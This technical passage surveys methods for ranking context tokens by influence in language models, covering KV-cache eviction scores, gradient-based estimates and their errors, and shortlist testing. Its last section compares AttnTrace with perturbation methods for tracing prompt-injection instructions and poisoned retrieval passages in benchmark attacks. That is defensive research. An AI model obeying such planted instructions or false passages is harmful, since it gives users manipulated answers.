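DropKV gained 2.4 to 7.7 points over SnapKV, which uses attention alone. Nearly all of the gain came from two of the eleven tasks, both of them tests of finding planted text. On one, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 16.4 to 81.6, and on the other, Mistral-7B's rose from 47.8 to 92.2. On LongBench, which has more realistic tasks, the gains were 1.1 to 1.6 points.

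Zhang and colleagues attribute DropKV's gain over SnapKV to the values, but DropKV also squares each effect before adding, which changes how the queries combine. Suppose one token receives a weight of 0.08 from a single query, and another receives 0.015 from each of the eight queries. SnapKV ranks the second token higher, with a total of 0.12 against 0.08. Summing the squared weights ranks the first higher, with 0.0064 against 0.0018. Comparing DropKV with a version of SnapKV that squares its weights would show how much of the gain comes from the values. On LongBench, Bilal and colleagues found almost no difference when they replaced the deletion formula in LORE-KV with attention, though the method's sampled queries may already have identified most of the tokens the answer needed.

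The formula adds little time if the implementation is efficient. For a 128K-token prompt, a simple implementation used about 9 GB of temporary memory, while a fused kernel used 17 MB. For a 32K-token prompt and 500 decoding steps, Mistral-7B took 16.2 seconds with DropKV, 16.4 with SnapKV and 19.1 without eviction.

### When single deletions mislead

Scores from deleting one token at a time can be worse than attention scores if the cache contains copies. In the earlier example, two identical tokens with value $v$ each had a weight of 0.45. Suppose the remaining 0.10 goes to a third token with value $u$, and the head can keep only one of the three.

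| Token | Attention weight | Shift if only this token is deleted | Shift if only this token is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.45 | $0.08(v-u)$ | $0.10(v-u)$ |
| Second copy | 0.45 | $0.08(v-u)$ | $0.10(v-u)$ |
| Third token | 0.10 | $0.10(v-u)$ | $0.90(v-u)$ |

(The signs of the shifts are left out.) The third token has the highest deletion score, so a rule that ranks tokens by single deletions keeps it and evicts both copies. Ranking by attention would have kept one of the copies instead. Keeping the third token changes the output nine times as much as keeping either copy.

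Zhang and colleagues prove that ranking by single deletions comes within a constant factor of the best choice if all the candidates have small weights and the differences $o - v$ point in broadly the same direction. The example breaks both conditions. The direction condition held in about 91% of the cases they checked for Llama and Mistral, and 76% for Qwen. Copies are also less of a problem when they receive little attention, because deleting all of them changes the output only slightly for the queries tested.

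CapKV, from Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction via a Unified Information-Theoretic Objective*, scores tokens by how much their values add to the others:

$$s_i = w_i\, v_i^\top M^{-1} v_i, \qquad M = I + \sum_j w_j\, v_j v_j^\top$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger if the token's key matches the average past query. If many tokens have values in the same direction, the matrix $M$ is large in that direction, and its inverse lowers their scores. With half of the cache, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.2 on LongBench with CapKV and 45.4 with SnapKV. With a quarter, it averaged 44.9 with CapKV and 42.1 with SnapKV.

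CapKV did not do better on every task. With a quarter of the cache, Qwen3-14B scored 57.9 on one code-completion dataset using CapKV and 67.4 using SnapKV. CapKV also doesn't fully solve the problem of copies, because it calculates all the scores at once. Two identical tokens lower each other's scores equally, so both can fall below the cutoff. Recalculating the scores after each eviction would raise the score of the remaining copy but would take much more computation.

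### Estimating every perturbation from one gradient

All these eviction scores stop at a single head or layer. A gradient describes how the model's final output responds to a small change in any token, including effects that pass through later layers. If $e_i$ is the vector that represents token $i$ at the input and $e_i'$ is the vector of a replacement, the estimated sensitivity is

$$S_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}\phi \cdot (e_i - e_i')$$

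where $\phi$ is the output measured, such as the log-probability of the response. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}\phi$ contains the slope of $\phi$ with respect to each number in $e_i$.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all tokens because $\phi$ is a single number. The pass starts at the output and uses the gradients at each layer to calculate those at the layer below, until it reaches the input tokens. Each estimate then requires only a dot product, and the same gradients work for any number of possible replacements.

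A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass, so estimating the effects of replacing all 8,000 tokens in the earlier example takes about as much computation as three scoring passes. The estimate also requires much more memory than ordinary inference, because the software must store intermediate results from every layer.

The size of the gradient alone, as used in the comparison with AT2, leaves out the difference $e_i - e_i'$. It measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in an unspecified direction, which may have little to do with the effect of deleting the token. In the *AttnTrace* tests, a gradient-based score had a precision of only 0.05 to 0.33.

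### Saturation and cancellation

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the original token to its replacement. The softmax often breaks this assumption. If the scaled match between a query and a key changes by a small amount $\Delta$, the attention weight $a$ changes by about $a(1-a)\Delta$. If the weight starts at 0.99 and the match falls by 10, the estimated new weight is about 0.89, but the actual new weight is about 0.004.

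A very small weight has the opposite problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight $a$ becomes large only after the match rises by about $\log(1/a)$. For a weight of 0.001, raising the match by 6.9 increases the weight to about 0.5, but the slope predicts that the weight will increase by only 0.007.

The deletion formula gives the error of a slope-based estimate for one head. If we gradually reduce a token's contribution to the softmax's sum to zero, extrapolating from the initial slope gives a change of $a(v-o)$, whereas the actual change is $\frac{a}{1-a}(v-o)$. The estimate is almost exact for a weight of 0.01 but only a tenth of the actual change for a weight of 0.9, so it is least accurate for the tokens the head weights most heavily.

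*AtP* (2024) reduces the error from saturation by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. With this change, the estimate missed far fewer important queries and keys.

Cancellation is another known source of error. In the earlier example, one head raised the logit of "Mary" by 2 and another lowered it by 1.5, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimates the first effect as 1.5 and gets the second right, the two estimates cancel and the token appears to have no effect. Gradients also share leave-one-out's problem with repeated facts, because they describe how the output responds while all the copies are still present.

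### How accurate gradient estimates are

The best measurements of these errors come from research on attention heads and other internal components rather than tokens. Researchers replace a component's output with its output on another text, measure the effect, and compare that effect with the gradient's estimate. Errors for tokens may differ because a change at the input passes through more layers.

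The accuracy of the estimates varied greatly between studies. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), estimates for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects, but a rank correlation of only 0.60. The estimates identified most of the heads with large effects, including 95% of the top 20, but ranked the many heads with small effects less accurately.

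Across 14 combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the average error for the five most important components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% when the model had to choose between two names and 53% when it had to recall facts.

They reduced the error by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

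$$\phi(z+\delta) - \phi(z) \approx \nabla\phi \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $z$ is the component's original output, $\delta$ is the change, and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. On the name task, this correction lowered Llama-3.1-8B's error from 20% to 8%, and dividing the change into five steps lowered it to under 4%. But with Pythia-410M on the same task, the single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for a second-order estimate.

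This correction wouldn't help much with token sensitivity. Its extra term requires at least one more backward pass for each component, so applying it to tokens would take more computation than measuring the actual effect by perturbing each token and running one forward pass per token.

### Testing only a shortlist

An inexpensive estimate can also be used to decide which tests to run. In the example with 400 sentences and an 8,000-token prompt, a tester could proceed as follows:

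1. Score all 400 sentences by attention, with average attention or AT2.
2. Select the 40 sentences with the highest scores.
3. Delete each of these in turn and measure the change in the response's log-probability.
4. Rank the 40 sentences by the measured changes and ignore their attention scores.

If the 40 sentences are spread evenly through the prompt and the tester reuses the cache, the tests take about 21 scoring passes, a tenth as many as the full leave-one-out test. The tests also correct errors where a sentence is on the list because a sink or an irrelevant but surprising word in it drew attention. Deleting such a sentence changes little, so it drops to the bottom of the ranking.

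The tests cannot correct the opposite error, because a sentence that attention wrongly leaves off the list never gets tested. Suppose five sentences strongly affect the answer, and attention ranks four of them in the top 40 but the fifth at number 60. Testing the top 40 then gives exact results for those four and nothing for the fifth. Zhang and Wang found an error of this kind with gradient estimates in GPT-2. One head had the seventh-largest measured effect but ranked 27th by its estimate, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it.

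Attention scores can miss a sentence because only a few of the many heads use it, or because later tokens already contain its information and the response attends to them instead. Testing a longer list of sentences reduces this risk, but the computation grows in proportion to the list's length.

One extra test can reveal that the shortlist is missing something. The tester deletes all 360 sentences that are not on the shortlist and measures the log-probability of the response again. This takes about 0.15 scoring passes because so little text remains. If the log-probability hardly changes, the shortlist contains enough information to produce the response. If it falls sharply, the tester can restore half of the deleted sentences, see whether the log-probability recovers, and keep halving the group that contains the missing sentence. This search takes about nine tests if one sentence is missing.

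A large fall is less conclusive, since removing 90% of a prompt may disturb the model for other reasons. A small fall also doesn't prove that the omitted sentences had no influence, because some may repeat facts from the list.

### Time and accuracy in tracing attacks

*AttnTrace* (Wang et al.) draws 30 random subsets of the context, each with 40% of the texts. It scores each text in a subset by the average attention to that text's five most-attended tokens, then averages the scores over the subsets. Smaller subsets are less likely to contain several malicious texts that divide the attention between them.

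The table compares it with perturbation tests on Llama-3.1-8B. In MuSiQue, the attacker inserted an instruction five times into documents of about 11,000 words. In HotpotQA, the attacker added five false passages to a search collection, and the model received 50 passages.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds | HotpotQA, precision | HotpotQA, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |
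| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |

AttnTrace was 17 to 19 times faster than TracLLM and more precise on both datasets. But the last method in the table is also a perturbation test, like TracLLM. It gives the model one text at a time and measures the probability of the manipulated answer. It was about four to five times faster than AttnTrace because its contexts are so short, and it was nearly as precise on MuSiQue. However, it can miss texts that have an effect only in combination.

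Leave-one-out did so badly because deleting one of five malicious texts leaves four others that can produce the same answer. Its scores may still accurately measure what each deletion does. The benchmark tests whether a method finds the planted texts, so high precision on it doesn't establish that the method predicts the effects of single deletions well.
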